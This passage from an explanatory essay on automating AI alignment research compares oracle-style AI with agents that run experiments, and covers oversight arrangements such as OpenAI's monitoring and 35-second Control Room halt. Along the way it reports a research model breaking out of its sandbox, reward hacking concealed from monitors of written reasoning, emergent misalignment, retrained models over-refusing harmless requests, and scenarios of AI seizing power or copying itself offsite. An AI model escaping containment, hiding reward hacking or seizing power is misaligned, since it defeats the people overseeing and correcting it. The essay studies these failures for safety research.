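| Later automation | Agents propose, people steer | Agents | Open | People | People, but agents draft much of the assessment | Open |
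| Hand-off | Open | AI | AI | Open | AI | Open |

The plans are clearest about who judges the results. Before hand-off, people always make the final judgment. Hand-off is narrower than its name suggests, since Carlsmith defines it by who ensures the safety and quality of the research. After hand-off, a company's board could still cut off the computing power or refuse to release a model that the AI researchers had pronounced safe.

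Approval of individual runs gets the least attention, although it determines how much review still happens inside the laboratory before actions take effect. Someone who reviews only the results can reject a bad method but can't undo the training run. That matters little if the run produced a slightly worse chat model, but it would matter a good deal if the model could break out of its sandbox.

### Approval and interruption at OpenAI

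Companies address this decision mostly in general security and deployment rules that also cover alignment research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages of a model's life. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report on the document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model starts in isolated research environments, then moves to everyday use by OpenAI's staff, and finally to release outside the company. Before each move, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards.

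OpenAI doesn't have a person look at every action during the research stage, because training involves too many actions and research can use larger groups of agents than any public product does. The company mentions a project in which 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent asked for permission once an hour and each request took a minute to consider, more than 160 people would have to work without a break to answer them all.

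OpenAI relies instead on isolation and monitoring, both of which it strengthened after a research model broke out of its isolated environment in July 2026. Software monitors all the output of its most advanced models. If a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and the job stops automatically. Staff can also halt a research job through a central system called Control Room, which cuts off the job's model output within 35 seconds. This works even if the researcher who wrote the program forgot to include a way to stop it.

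Being able to halt an agent is a weaker protection than reviewing its work before it takes effect. A monitored agent keeps working until something stops it, even if its overseer is slow or distracted, whereas an oracle's answer can do no harm before someone reads it. A 35-second delay is short, but it starts only once a person or program notices the problem.

A model gains much more freedom when OpenAI's staff start using it for ordinary work. It can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Some actions also need approval again at this stage. Employees who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, generally must turn on Auto-Review, which flags actions that look dangerous and sends them back to the user. An agent could therefore run hundreds of routine tests without interruption but would still have to stop before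 taking an action flagged as risky.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also proposes a check on the largest runs. It argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI wants this documentation to eventually amount to a safety case, a thorough argument from evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear power require. Because the proposal concerns the training of a company's most advanced models, it would not require anyone to approve each small experiment that an alignment agent ran on a model like the ones in Anthropic's study.

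### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require all frontier developers to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

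As worded, the promise covers only capabilities research, so a new model could start on alignment research the day its training ends. Someone then has to decide whether a project counts as alignment or capabilities research, which is difficult because the two overlap, as Leike described in 2022. For example, a better way of learning from unreliable labels would help people supervise a superhuman model, but it could also help a company train a more capable one from cheap, error-filled data.

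The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if Anthropic can no longer control its AI after six more generations of Claude, waiting 14 days each time delays that point by 84 days. He would have the company stop building such systems altogether. The six generations are an assumption, and he suspects the real number is smaller. But the total delay is a fair way to measure the wait, since Amodei presents it as a first step toward a speed limit.

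Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks a slowdown of many years is needed to make the risk very small, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). "Nebulous" describes OpenAI's plan for its 2028 researcher better than its plan for the intern. OpenAI has said which decisions people keep while the intern works, but its phrase for the 2028 researcher, "under human supervision", could describe almost any arrangement short of hand-off.

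### How much of the work AI does now

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That is a little over three working days, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim that its intern can do tasks lasting a few days. The two aren't quite comparable, because METR's tasks are mostly in software and have answers that it can check.

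METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued until March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher, time horizons would double between four and five times and reach roughly 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. Many research projects take no longer than that. The trend may not last, and a project whose results are difficult to check may be harder for AI than a software task of the same length.

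A time horizon, like the phrase "human-level", describes a model's ability, not how much autonomy it is given. A model that can work for 27 hours can still stop every hour to ask for approval, and a much weaker one can run unattended all weekend if its owners accept a high failure rate.

Google DeepMind has published a figure that comes closer to measuring autonomy. In October 2026, it reported that about 88% of changes to its code still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But the human part in those changes could be anything from typing one sentence of instructions to rewriting most of the code. The figure also covers only code changes, and an agent can make many of those while people choose the question, pay for the computers and decide what the results mean.

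OpenAI reports that its researchers often run several coding agents at once, and that they are writing more code and doing more experiments than before. The agents also succeed more often at increasingly complex tasks. But OpenAI doesn't expect its overall research progress to increase as quickly as these measures, because AI research has many other potential bottlenecks.

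## Why can't alignment research be done by answering questions alone?

Leike's 2022 plan called for an AI to propose ideas and people to pick out the good ones. An AI that only answers questions can propose ideas, but in much of alignment research, nobody can tell which ones are good until someone has trained a model and tested it.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In one kind, which he calls "number go up" research, they check whether a score has improved. Examples include raising PGR, the score that Anthropic's agents worked on, and making a chatbot less sycophantic, or less likely to flatter its users and agree with their mistakes. Both scores measure a trained model's behaviour, so getting them requires training and testing a model.

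"Normal science" deals with less clear-cut questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. Carlsmith's examples include two findings from 2025 that required experiments. Betley and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on insecure code became notably misaligned. Baker and colleagues found that training a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning hid but didn't remove its reward hacking (raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure). Carlsmith also counts mathematics as normal science, because people have reliable ways to check a proof, though mathematics doesn't need experiments.

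People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples include a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues to make AI safer through debates between AIs, and a 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of the risk that training produces a model with goals of its own. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual, because physicists could test its predictions. Debate has become partly testable too. Researchers can assign one AI to argue for a true answer and another for a false one, then see which answer is accepted by a judge who doesn't know the truth.

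When no experiment can yet settle a question, an AI that only answers questions is at no disadvantage to one that can run experiments. In the other two kinds of research, it can suggest what to try, but someone still has to try it, except in the case of proofs.

### What training does to a model

The insecure-code result shows why. From the training data alone, one could have argued that the models would only write worse code, or that they would become careless in general. Instead they became misaligned on subjects unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment. Researchers have since found it in many model families and sizes, but according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), they still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects.

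Sometimes the training data contains no visible warning of the behaviour a model will learn from it. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) cites work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's behaviour by training on number sequences that the other model generated. The training procedure also matters. The same paper found that updating only the last three layers of a network can let a model learn its intended subject without spreading unsafe behaviour to other subjects. Someone who knew the data but not which layers would be updated could easily predict the wrong outcome.

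*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reports that training on particular good traits also made models better behaved across a range of tests. Teaching a model to behave well during pre-training might therefore help it resist emergent misalignment when it is later trained on bad data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this on four models. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets, even though some had started with much lower rates of misalignment than others. Before the test, an AI that only answered questions could have given plausible arguments for either result.

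A theory would have some regularities to build on. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* found that the rate of a behaviour in the subject a model was trained on is linearly related to its rate in another subject, once both rates are put on a suitable statistical scale. For any given pair of subjects, the line is largely the same across model families and sizes. An oracle that knew the line could make useful predictions. But researchers found it by fine-tuning models, and to use it for a new model, they must first measure how that model behaves in the subject it was trained on.

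### Could a better oracle predict the results?

A very capable oracle might predict many of these results without running any experiments. To test how well current models can do this, Chen, Lee and colleagues compiled more than 5,000 questions for *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make it more prone to a failure such as deception. The researchers knew the answers because they had fine-tuned the models.

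Each forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models forecasting the effects of training on themselves scored 0.45.

A forecaster that Chen and colleagues built for the purpose scored 0.80. An AI rates how strongly and how broadly the training data pushes a model toward misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines those ratings with the target model's behaviour before training and how often each kind of failure appeared in past training runs. The system worked on datasets it hadn't seen and on models stronger than those it had learned from, which is good evidence that forecasting can improve a great deal. But it had to learn from past experiments. *TuneAhead* (2026), which forecasts how well a fine-tuned model will perform,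 likewise draws on more than 1,300 complete training runs, plus the first 100 steps of the new run.

Some of the information needed to predict the effects of training is already inside a model before training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict its detailed alignment scores afterward. Predicting the size of an effect can be harder than predicting its direction. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method for detecting hidden biases that keyword searches of the training data miss. In one test, the method correctly predicted that a bias would appear, but it predicted a rate of 23.2%, and the actual rate after training was 63.4%.

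More recent models are fairly good at predicting the results of ordinary machine-learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five models the full code for a solution, its score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results. The researchers estimate that always picking the idea it ranked highest would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea available.

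One of Opus 5.5's wrong predictions involved a program that identifies dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra, asked for a plausible change that would make the program worse, suggested a much stronger penalty on large weights. Opus 5.5 agreed that this would do substantial harm, but the program improved substantially. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so chance may explain some of the wrong predictions. They conclude that predictions can already help people decide which experiments to run but "cannot yet replace running the experiments".

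A future oracle that was almost always right could replace thousands of experiments, but people would still need some experiments, though perhaps not many, to find out that it was right. If they checked 100 of its predictions at random and all 100 were correct, they could be about 95% confident that it was wrong on fewer than 3% of such questions. This is because an oracle that was wrong 3% of the time would get through 100 checks without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

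The guarantee covers only questions like the ones people sampled. A new training method or a much larger model might require new checks, and nobody can safely check how a superintelligent AI would behave if it had a real chance to take over. Developers who follow the oracle's advice also have to train the model it recommends, and it would be reckless not to test that model once it exists.

### Choosing the next experiment

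Experiments reveal more when researchers can use the result of each one to choose the next. Suppose researchers want to know how much bad medical advice a training set can contain before a model becomes misaligned, and they have enough compute for six training runs. If they must choose all six in advance, they can do little better than space them evenly, which locates the threshold to within about 14 percentage points. If they choose one at a time, they can start with 50% bad advice, move to 25% if the model becomes misaligned or 75% if it doesn't, and keep halving the range, which locates the threshold to within 1.6 points. This assumes a sharp threshold and clear results. The advantage shrinks when results are noisier, but researchers can still use early runs to decide which later ones to repeat.

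More computers don't make up for fewer rounds of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that a longer run gives a researcher more chances to learn from results, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments per round. Their benchmark tests how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results. The model describes each experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads a report before designing the next. Claude Opus 5.5 did better on this benchmark than the human experts.

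A model can therefore direct a series of experiments while producing only text, as an oracle does, but the no-feedback restriction would forbid this. A person could take the coding agent's place, reviewing each output before it has any effect and passing the results back in the next question, but this would be slow. The training runs in Anthropic's April 2026 study took less than two hours each, so an agent could complete the search for the threshold in half a day. If a person checked the results and started a new run once each working day, the search would take more than a week. Carlsmith considers the computer speed of experiments on AI models a special strength of alignment research, and waiting for a person at every step gives up much of that speed.

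### Fifty ideas with a 5% chance each

Even without learning from one experiment to the next, testing helps a great deal when most ideas fail. Suppose an AI proposes 50 ways to make a model more honest, and each has an independent 5% chance of working. People who adopt one without testing it will succeed 5% of the time. If they have a perfect test and try all 50, they will find at least one that works unless every idea fails. Their chance of success is:

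1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the test passes every idea that works, but also 5% of those that don't. On average, 2.5 of the 50 ideas work and pass, and about 2.4 of the other 47.5 pass too. Someone who adopts a passing idea at random then has about a 51% chance of getting one that works. That is about ten times the chance for an untested idea, but far below 92%.

A second, independent test with the same error rate would reduce the expected number of false successes from 2.4 to about 0.1. Around 95% of the ideas that passed both tests would then be real successes. Repeating the first test might help much less, since an idea that passed because of a flaw in the test would probably pass again.

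The ideas must also be independent. If all 50 depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being true, they will work or fail together, and testing 50 is no better than testing one. When Anthropic's agents had no assigned starting points, they concentrated on a few kinds of method, which made their ideas less independent.

An oracle could save much of the work by helping researchers decide what to test, even if its advice is a poor substitute for testing. Suppose it recommends 80% of the ideas that work and 20% of those that don't. Researchers who adopted a recommended idea without testing it would succeed about 17% of the time. If they had the perfect test and used it only on recommended ideas, they would run about 12 tests instead of 50 and still find a working idea about 87% of the time.

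There is less reason to test ideas as they get better. When Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would improve a score, 88% of Claude Fable 5.1's suggestions did. But these were changes to middling solutions to old machine-learning competitions, where improvements were known to exist. We don't know that about an open alignment problem, so a much lower success rate seems more realistic there.

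### Where answers are enough

AI has made a lot of progress in mathematics by answering questions. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding the solutions to an earlier batch of ten problems cost about $2,000 in model usage.

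Most of the model's attempts failed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and that it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems it tried. That is close to the 5% in the example above. But mathematicians have a far better way to check results than alignment researchers do. About 42% of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. One paper on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of its result is nine lines. A mathematician can read those nine lines, let the computer check the proof, and accept the result without following the rest.

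A formal proof is very close to the kind of answer that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted from an oracle in 2012. Informal proofs are less reliable. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

Some alignment research could also produce results that a computer can check. Carlsmith mentions attempts to formalise reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. He also mentions attempts to formalise what it means to defend a model against backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. An oracle could prove theorems in either area, and a computer could check the proofs. But Carlsmith classes both as conceptual research. A computer can't judge whether a definition of a backdoor covers the ones that matter, so people must. Nor can it judge whether a trained model meets a theorem's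 assumptions, and people may need experiments to find out.

Oracles are also useful for criticism, because a flaw can be hard to find but easy to recognise. Armstrong and O'Rourke found a problem with their own counterfactual oracle by thinking about what people would do if they faced a blank screen. An oracle can also criticise an experiment before anyone runs it. If researchers plan to fine-tune a model on bad medical advice, the oracle might suggest training a second model on good medical advice, to separate the effect of the bad advice from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The researchers can see why the second model is useful without running anything.

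In the rest of conceptual research, an oracle loses little by being unable to run experiments, but people have no strong check on its answers. Experiments can still help people find better ways to question it. For example, Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then testing whether physicists who don't know the field well can use the AI to reproduce them. If one way of questioning the AI reliably led to the right results, people would have some reason to trust the answers it produces on alignment questions they can't judge themselves.

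## How much better is the research when the AI can run experiments?

The cleanest test would be to give one model the same alignment problem twice, with and without permission to run experiments. The closest published comparison is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, revised from their August report), which compared Anthropic's agents with human researchers who could propose methods but not test them. The agents did much better, but being able to run experiments was only one of their advantages.

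### Ten failures, five agents each

Chen and colleagues chose ten ways in which a model can misbehave. Several are familiar from chatbots, such as sycophancy and hallucination (making claims that the source doesn't support). Others matter more for agents, such as seeking power and prompt injection (obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document). For each failure, they picked a small open model, with roughly two to seven billion weights, that still had plenty of room to improve.

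Four AI "librarians" first surveyed the published research. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the failure in parallel. Each agent proposed a way to retrain the small model, got the monitor's approval for its code, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received its scores. The monitor rejected any training data that came from Claude or another larger model, so the agents couldn't simply teach the small model to imitate Claude. They worked until the scores stopped rising, for at most 48 hours, and proposed 1,601 methods across the ten failures.

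Every attempt began in a fresh session, but each agent kept a file of its past attempts and their results. It could also read the other agents' results on a shared forum.

### How the score works

On each safety test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model is honest on 60% of questions before training and 90% afterward, the method has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score. PGR is calculated similarly, but it uses the gap to the score of a model trained on correct labels. A perfect score may be impossible to reach, so percentages from the two studies aren't comparable.

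Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. For three tests, this means multiplying the three results together and taking the cube root. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap has an ordinary average of 63%, but its geometric mean is:

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43

If a method brings no improvement on one of the tests, its overall score is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by mastering the easiest test and ignoring the others.

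Chen and colleagues had one team work on a single prompt-injection test, and its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. Of two related tests that the team hadn't worked on, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. It closed 69% on a third unfamiliar test, so it was useful beyond the test it was developed on, but it would have been hard to predict where it would work.

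### What the agents achieved

With the full set of tests, the agents' best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. They closed 82% for deception and 67% for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests.

Each failure also had a test that the agents never saw. On all ten of these tests, the method at the top of the agents' leaderboard did better than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues then audited one leading method per failure with Petri. In this tool, an AI invents situations that might lead a model to misbehave and rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The methods reduced misbehaviour in almost every comparison, including on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had trained.

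A higher score didn't always mean a safer model, though. The untrained model's deception rating was 7.5 (lower is safer). A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced it to 5.4 and the winning method to 5.7, a difference small enough to be noise. For prompt injection, the middle method cut the rating from 8.7 to 2.5 and the winner cut it to 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they treat the pattern as an open question. If it holds up, moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top improved safety much less than one would expect from the scores.

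### What the capability check missed

Retraining can make a model safer but less useful, so Chen and colleagues also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

This check detects only large losses. The instruction-following test used 200 prompts. If a model handles about 70% of them correctly, the confidence interval extends about 6 points either way, so the two intervals overlap until the model has lost almost 13 points. Chen and colleagues also estimate that a method could pass unless it lowered the score by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the method for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10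 points. An early version of the abstract described the agents as "preserving general capability", which the revised version changed to "largely preserving".

A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights, and Chen and colleagues added a check for whether the model refused harmless requests. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6%. Another scored 48.0% but failed because the model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods that the checks rejected, 69 failed for this reason.

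### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt per idea

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Participants had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method and its data, under the same rules as the agents, and could use AI to search for papers and help with the writing. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea, trained the model three times and scored the result. The participants had no chance to see a score and revise their idea.

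The agents did better than the humans on all seven failures, but their lead on deception is much smaller when each side's best method is compared. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the agents' best methods over several runs, while the 20% is the average of six human ideas, good and bad. The best human idea closed 68% of the gap on the safety tests, compared with 82% for the agents' best method in the main run.

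The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to outscore the best human idea, but some cases were easy. Every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, so the agents only needed any valid method scoring above zero. The one human idea for power seeking failed the capability check. On the four alignment failures where a valid human idea scored above zero, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours.

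Even so, the agents were cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour in model usage, so five of them working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, plus the computing for their experiments. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

### What else could explain the agents' lead

The comparison is between human researchers who couldn't run experiments and AI agents that could, so it changes two things at once. If Opus 4.8 has better ideas about retraining small models than these researchers do, it might have won without running any experiments.

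The agents also benefited from luck, because their result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods all truly closed 40% of the gap, and measurement error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 53% on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The held-out tests and audits show that the agents' improvements were real, but they don't correct the size of the lead for this bias.

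The scoring rule was also harder on people who had one attempt. A researcher whose idea greatly improved results on two tests but slightly worsened them on a third would get zero. An agent with the same result could see which test got worse and fix the method before its next attempt.

The best ideas for reducing deception suggest that this kind of repair mattered. The human and the AI proposed the same basic method, which trains a model to give the same answer when a user presses it to lie as it would without pressure. The human's version focused on prompts where the model had given in. The AI's version used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, to teach the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it was told. Much of the difference was in details like these, which are easier to get right by trial and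 error.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that each started from one human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help with jailbreaks either. Those teams explored more widely at first but lost the extra variety within about 20 methods. The weak-to-strong agents, by contrast, had done better with different starting points.

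All the agents had read the same survey of human research before they began, which weakens this result as evidence against human ideas. The result still suggests that an agent that can test its work doesn't depend much on its starting point.

### The missing control

A better experiment would have Opus 4.8 propose methods without running anything. Chen and colleagues could score a single proposal, as they did for each human idea, and also score 150 proposals written in advance and keep the best. The difference between those two scores would measure the benefit of testing many ideas and picking the best. Comparing the best of 150 with the agents' actual result would measure what the agents gained by learning from each test before proposing the next method.

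The agents' early attempts are a partial substitute for a test in which the AI can only propose ideas. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed only 10% of the gap, and no valid method the five agents tried in the first 14.5 hours, including their first proposals, did better. They went on to reach 67%. On sycophancy, they took 7.4 hours to beat a human idea that had closed 12%, and finished at 26%. If Opus 4.8 had been allowed only to propose ideas, it would probably have done no better than the humans on these two failures.

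That inference isn't certain. An agent that knows it has many attempts may start with something simple and save its cleverer ideas for later, whereas a person with a single attempt has to submit their best idea. Early attempts also did better on other failures. Averaged over all ten failures, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. But a quarter of a run is enough to test about 40 methods, which is already a lot.

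*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) reports part of the missing control, from a neighbouring field. The researchers asked GPT-5 for ways to train a small language model faster. In one condition, GPT-5 saw how its earlier ideas had performed before proposing more. In the other, it proposed the same number of ideas without seeing any results, and the researchers kept the best one. The two conditions were about level after the first 80 ideas, but the one with feedback was well ahead from the second round on. Since every idea in both conditions was tested, the lead must have come from the feedback and not from having more ideas to choose from.

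Testing many ideas and keeping the best can also help a lot without feedback. On a second task, improving a small model's mathematics, the standard method reached 48.0% accuracy. The best of 50 ideas that Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed without feedback reached 60.4%. With feedback, the same model reached 69.4% after about 150 ideas. Selection produced more than half of this improvement, and feedback and the extra ideas produced the rest. Selection helped less on the training-speed task, where the best of 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Opus without feedback achieved only about 16% of the reduction in prediction error that the model reached with feedback and 800 ideas.

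Si and colleagues also compared the AI with people who could run experiments. The best student in a Stanford course scored 68.8% on the mathematics task, almost the same as the AI. The AI cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took only 2.1 minutes. The models tested are older than Opus 4.8, and the tasks concern capability, not safety. Still, the results give reason to doubt that agents would have beaten the 28 safety researchers so easily if the researchers could have tested and revised their ideas.

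Other automated systems show a similar pattern. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), an AI system worked on 49 problems from recent machine-learning papers. Most of the best ideas appeared early, but after the first round the system was much more likely to select an idea it had revised than one of its original proposals. In *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an earlier Anthropic agent built to fix safety failures reduced sycophancy and political bias more than baselines that did not adapt.

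### Ideas written in advance

While building the agents for the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues tried having Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before any experiments began. Agents given these ideas improved their scores much more slowly than agents that started with only a vague direction and came up with ideas as they worked.

One reason was that the ideas in the pool were too similar, and many were variations on self-training. Asking for more ideas and having Claude check and debate them helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem. The other was that many ideas sounded well founded but didn't work. An agent committed to such an idea kept using computing power on it instead of changing course after the first bad result.

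This comparison is closer to the missing control than the comparison with humans, because Claude wrote the ideas in both cases and the problem was an alignment problem. Both sets of agents could run experiments, so they differed in whether Claude saw any results before settling on its ideas. Wen and colleagues noticed the pattern during development and didn't confirm it at full scale, so it is evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

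A fixed workflow held back earlier versions of the agents, which had to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick check, do the full training and analyse the results, in that order. Even when an idea depended on an untested assumption, the agent had to go on to a full training run. An agent that could choose its own steps would first test the assumption with a small experiment, and would train the full model only if the assumption held.

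Restricting what the agents could try also worsened their results. In one of the sycophancy experiments, Chen and colleagues let the agents create any training data but allowed only the most basic form of fine-tuning. The agents closed 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when they could use any training method. The restricted agents had proposed more methods than any other team in this comparison, so a shortage of attempts doesn't explain the poor result. Allowing one more technique, in which a frozen copy of the model acts as its teacher, raised the figure to 18.7%.

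Chen and colleagues also removed some of the feedback by preventing the five agents from seeing one another's results. The agents then closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 23.3%. However, the researchers ran each version only once, and repeated runs of the same version can differ by more than this 6.2-point drop.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In the experiments described so far, a strong model retrained much weaker ones. If AI is to help align its successors, it will have to work on models more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues therefore asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by a general index of model ability. The early version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally does before release.

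Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, using Petri audits to measure all ten failures together. Training on its best dataset, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

The two percentages are less comparable than they look, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise this particular audit score and kept the best of its attempts, while Anthropic's alignment training also has to prevent failures that the audit didn't measure, such as political bias. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The result does show that a model can make substantial, measurable improvements to a slightly stronger one when it can test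 its work. It's hard to say how much of the 65% came from testing, because there was no comparison with a version of Sonnet 5 that wrote a single dataset and stopped.

How far the advantage extends will also depend on how long experiments take. Chen and colleagues expect that some of the harder failures will appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers will need many such runs to measure them reliably. In the main study, an agent could make about 30 attempts in two days. If each attempt took two days, it could make only one, the same number as the human researchers. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which methods will work, so that agents can save the long experiments for the most promising ideas.

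## Can experiments show that a more capable AI is safe?

Anthropic's agents worked on failures that researchers could test directly, such as sycophancy in a small model, where a bad answer does no harm. The main worry with a much more capable AI is that it would seize power if it had a real chance to. Testing this directly would mean giving it that chance, and if the AI took it, people might be unable to retrain it.

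Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can safely test an AI only before it is powerful enough to kill them, but that its alignment has to last afterward. They call this the fundamental difficulty in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare it to testing whether a co-worker called Bob would be a good dictator of the whole country by making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

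The objection applies to human researchers too, but it limits what an AI gains from running its own experiments, because an agent that could run thousands of them still couldn't run the one that would show whether a more capable AI is safe.

### Safe feedback and direct feedback

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. For example, giving a new drug to a patient is very informative but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a petri dish is safe but may not show how a patient would respond.

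Griffin thinks this trade-off is easier to manage in capabilities research. Suppose a company wants an AI that is good at making money. It could train the AI to increase the value of a virtual trading wallet, then a real one, and then a whole company by any legal means. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more risk, but the risk may rise gradually. Even at the last step, an irresponsible company could probably lose some money, learn from it and try again. The company can also judge work that is hard to score, such as a document about company culture, by its eventual effect on profits. AI researchers can likewise judge an idea by whether it ends up improving benchmark scores. Griffin claims only that the feedback isn't the dangerous part of this research, which may still produce a misaligned AI.

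Alignment researchers may have no intermediate test between small lab experiments and deploying a superintelligence. They can't release a misaligned one, watch the catastrophe and then adjust its weights. They could instead reward an AI for research that looks good to human reviewers, but that might only teach it to produce research that looks good. Griffin warns that if capabilities researchers remain better able to test their work and learn from the results while AI speeds up both fields, automated alignment research could fail even though the problem was solvable.

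He thinks much depends on how far today's experiments apply to superhuman AI and on how gradually models change. One reader replied that progress has been fast but very continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. Small gaps help because each new model resembles one that people already know. But even a small gain in ability can abruptly change what a model has the opportunity to do. For example, a model only slightly better at hacking than the last one might be the first that can copy itself to outside computers and stay there.

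### How good research could add up to a wrong conclusion

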